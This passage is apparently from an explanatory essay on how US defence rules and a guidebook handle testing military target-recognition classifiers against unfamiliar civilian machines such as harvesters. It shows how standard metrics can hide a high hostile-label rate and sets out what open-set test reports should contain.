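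The guidebook suggests measuring accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and response time. F1 combines precision (here the share of hostile labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real targets that receive one):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy can all look good even when the hostile-label rate is high. Suppose a test has 900 images of targets and 100 images of unfamiliar civilian machines, and the classifier gives a hostile label to 855 of the targets and 40 of the machines, a hostile-label rate of 40 per cent. Precision is still 855/895, or 95.5 per cent, and recall and F1 are both about 95 per cent. Accuracy is 91.5 per cent, because the classifier treats 915 of the 1,000 images correctly.

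The guidebook also describes automated searches for unusual results. An outlier search looks for values many standard deviations from the average, so it could easily miss a harvester. If the scores of correctly recognised armoured carriers average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a harvester scoring 0.82 is only 0.2 standard deviations from that average. A boundary search looks for conditions where the output changes rapidly. It could find the angle of the unloading tube at which the label switches from "unknown" to "tank", but only if the simulation includes a harvester.

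In failure path testing, testers give the system invalid or unexpected inputs to see whether it handles errors safely. But a photograph of a harvester is a valid image, and the software can label it "armoured carrier" without any sign of an error. Testers will notice the mistake only if they recorded the right answer beforehand.

A tester who follows this advice might well include a harvester. But the guidebook's sections on test adequacy, AI models and outlier searches do not include checking whether the training data contained harvesters, or counting how many harvesters are labeled hostile. For more on testing AI models, the guidebook refers readers to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is also guidance rather than a binding rule.

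### The binding rule on new data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testing, which evaluates whether a system works under realistic conditions. It covers both AI systems that only assist people and those that act independently, so it can apply to software that marks objects for analysts. It does not yet apply to generative AI and therefore probably does not cover a chat model that names vehicles in words.

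The manual distinguishes four data sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers. Only the testers hold the fourth, the independent test set. It must have "no common instance" with the other three, be "operationally representative", and contain "new examples (i.e., out-of-distribution samples)".

A tester could meet these requirements without using any unfamiliar civilian objects. An instance normally means a single item of data, so a new photograph of a tractor model from the training data would qualify. The new examples are meant to show robustness to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions", and known tanks in snow or seen from a steeper angle could do that. The extended operating conditions in the MSTAR programme were mostly changes of this kind.

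There is a good argument for reading the rule more strictly. If a force plans to use a classifier in a farming district, a test set with no farm machines is hardly representative. The manual also requires testers to define the operational space, collect evidence of performance across all of it, and set criteria for an adequate test. It gives two kinds of measure as examples. One compares the test data with the training data, and the other checks whether combinations of features found in the area of use also occur in the data. With the second, a tester might discover that tracked vehicles with large glass cabs are common in the district but missing from the test.

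Neither measure necessarily counts types of object. Photographs of tanks in fog may differ more from the training data than photographs of harvesters in sunshine, so a tester could raise the first measure by adding fog. The manual lists harm to users, equipment and other systems as examples of what system safety should prevent, but doesn't mention civilians there.

The manual sets no error rate and no minimum number of types to test. Each programme's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will derive other measures suited to the system. The officials who write the strategy could therefore add the hostile-label rate without changing the manual. They might require 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the types on a stated list receive a hostile label. Testers could show this if they tested 59 types drawn at random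 from the list and none received a hostile label.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is binding policy for weapons that select their own targets and for weapons whose operators select the targets. It does not cover unarmed platforms, such as drones used only for surveillance.

The directive requires realistic tests to show that these weapons are robust enough to minimise failures. The possible causes of failure include "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which could cover an encounter with an unfamiliar machine, but the testing rules do not mention objects unlike the training data. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. The Under Secretary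 of Defense for Research and Engineering must oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so any figures would be in other documents, which may not be public.

The wording most relevant to civilian objects is in the rules for a special review that certain autonomous weapons must pass before entering formal development. Three senior officials must verify that the design and planned use "accounts for risks to non-targets". They could ask for a hostile-label rate as evidence, but the directive does not require one. A weapon is exempt from this review if an operator selects the targets, even when a classifier suggests them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The general testing rules still apply in both cases.

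An approved weapon needs a new review if its intended targets or operating environment change substantially. Moving an autonomous weapon from open farmland to a port might require a new review, which would be a good time to test its classifier on cranes and reach stackers.

A revised version may have replaced the 2023 directive. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and the update was still pending in July 2026. On 8 June, Weaver (2026) reported on what appears to be the same order in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, which would put the deadline in early September.

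Just Security describes an unclear definition of "semi-autonomous" that the update could clarify. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the targets it engages, either individually or as a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks. A wider search would expose the classifier to more civilian objects, and any it mislabeled as hostile could be attacked without another human decision.

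The table compares the three documents.

| Document | Binding? | Inputs unlike the training data | Civilian objects | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Yes | Requires "out-of-distribution samples" | Not mentioned in the test procedures | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes | Not mentioned in the testing rules | "Non-targets", in the review of some weapons | None |
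| Autonomous systems guidebook | No | Suggests "unexpected inputs" | Vehicles, bystanders and structures as test conditions | None in its advice on testing AI models |

### Talks at the United Nations

As of July 2026, more than a decade of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had not produced a treaty that could require tests on unfamiliar objects. Just Security reported that month that states had not reached the main goals of the talks, partly because they disagree about how to define the weapons. The UN had hoped to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and a group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025.

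A separate UN process covers military AI beyond weapon systems. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, describe the General Assembly resolution of December 2024 that called for this examination. It could include recognition software such as Maven's, which is not itself a weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that poor or biased data can make military AI unpredictable, and they recommend high national standards for data and repeated legal reviews. A government could include open-set tests in such standards, although the recommendation is much more general.

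### What a test report should contain

Manual 5000.101 requires two kinds of document that could include the results of an open-set test. A data card explains where a data set came from and how people collected and labelled it. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance. The next table uses an invented test in a farming district to list what an outside reader would need from these cards.

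| Entry | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3, thermal camera, 1 to 3 km | Whether the force uses the same version at the same ranges |
| Hostile labels | "Tank" and "armoured carrier" | Which errors the testers counted |
| Threshold | 0.8, fixed by the developer a month before the test | Whether anyone adjusted it to suit the test objects |
| Sampling frame | 240 unfamiliar types found in 50 random map squares in August | Which place and season the result describes |
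| Types and images | 60 types drawn at random, 10 images of each | How much evidence the test provides |
| Training status | Testers searched the training images and found none of the 60 types | Whether the objects were really unfamiliar |
| Overall result | Hostile labels on 15 of 600 images and on at least one image of 2 of 60 types | Whether the rates by image and by type agree |
| Result by type | Tracked excavator 9 of 10, drilling truck 6 of 10, all others 0 of 10 | Which machines are at risk |
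| Missed targets | 12% at the same threshold and ranges | Whether the system simply rejects most objects |
| Custody | A separate test unit chose the objects and kept the images | Whether the developer could have trained on them |

With these entries, a reader can calculate figures that the testers left out. For example, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of types that fail, now with two failures instead of none, is the value of p that solves

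(1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 1,770p²(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05.

This gives about 10 per cent, even though the classifier put a hostile label on only 2.5 per cent of the images. (The formula treats the list as very long. With only 240 types on it, the true limit is slightly lower.)

If a report gives results by type of object and states what the testers counted as a type, readers can also weight the rates by how common each type is in another place.

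The report should also list any types that the testers drew but could not record. Suppose they drew 75 types, but the owners of 15 refused to allow images. If those 15 were mostly large machines, the remaining 60 are no longer a random sample. In the worst case, all 15 would have failed, and the share of failures would rise from 2 in 60 to 17 in 75, or 23 per cent.

The entry on custody should name who chose the objects, who decided the right labels, who ran the classifier and who kept the images afterwards. It should also state how many earlier versions of the classifier the testers had tried on the same objects, because withheld objects become less useful with each round of results.

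A military may be unwilling to publish everything, because an opponent who knew the threshold and the exact hostile labels might find it easier to disguise vehicles. It could still publish the civilian types, the sampling frame and the rate for each type, and show the remaining entries to an independent reviewer with security clearance.

Before the test, the testers could also publish a cryptographic hash of the object list and the image files. A hash is a short code calculated from the files, and changing even one image almost certainly produces a different code. The reviewer can recalculate the hash after the test to confirm that nobody removed an object, such as the excavator, after seeing the results.
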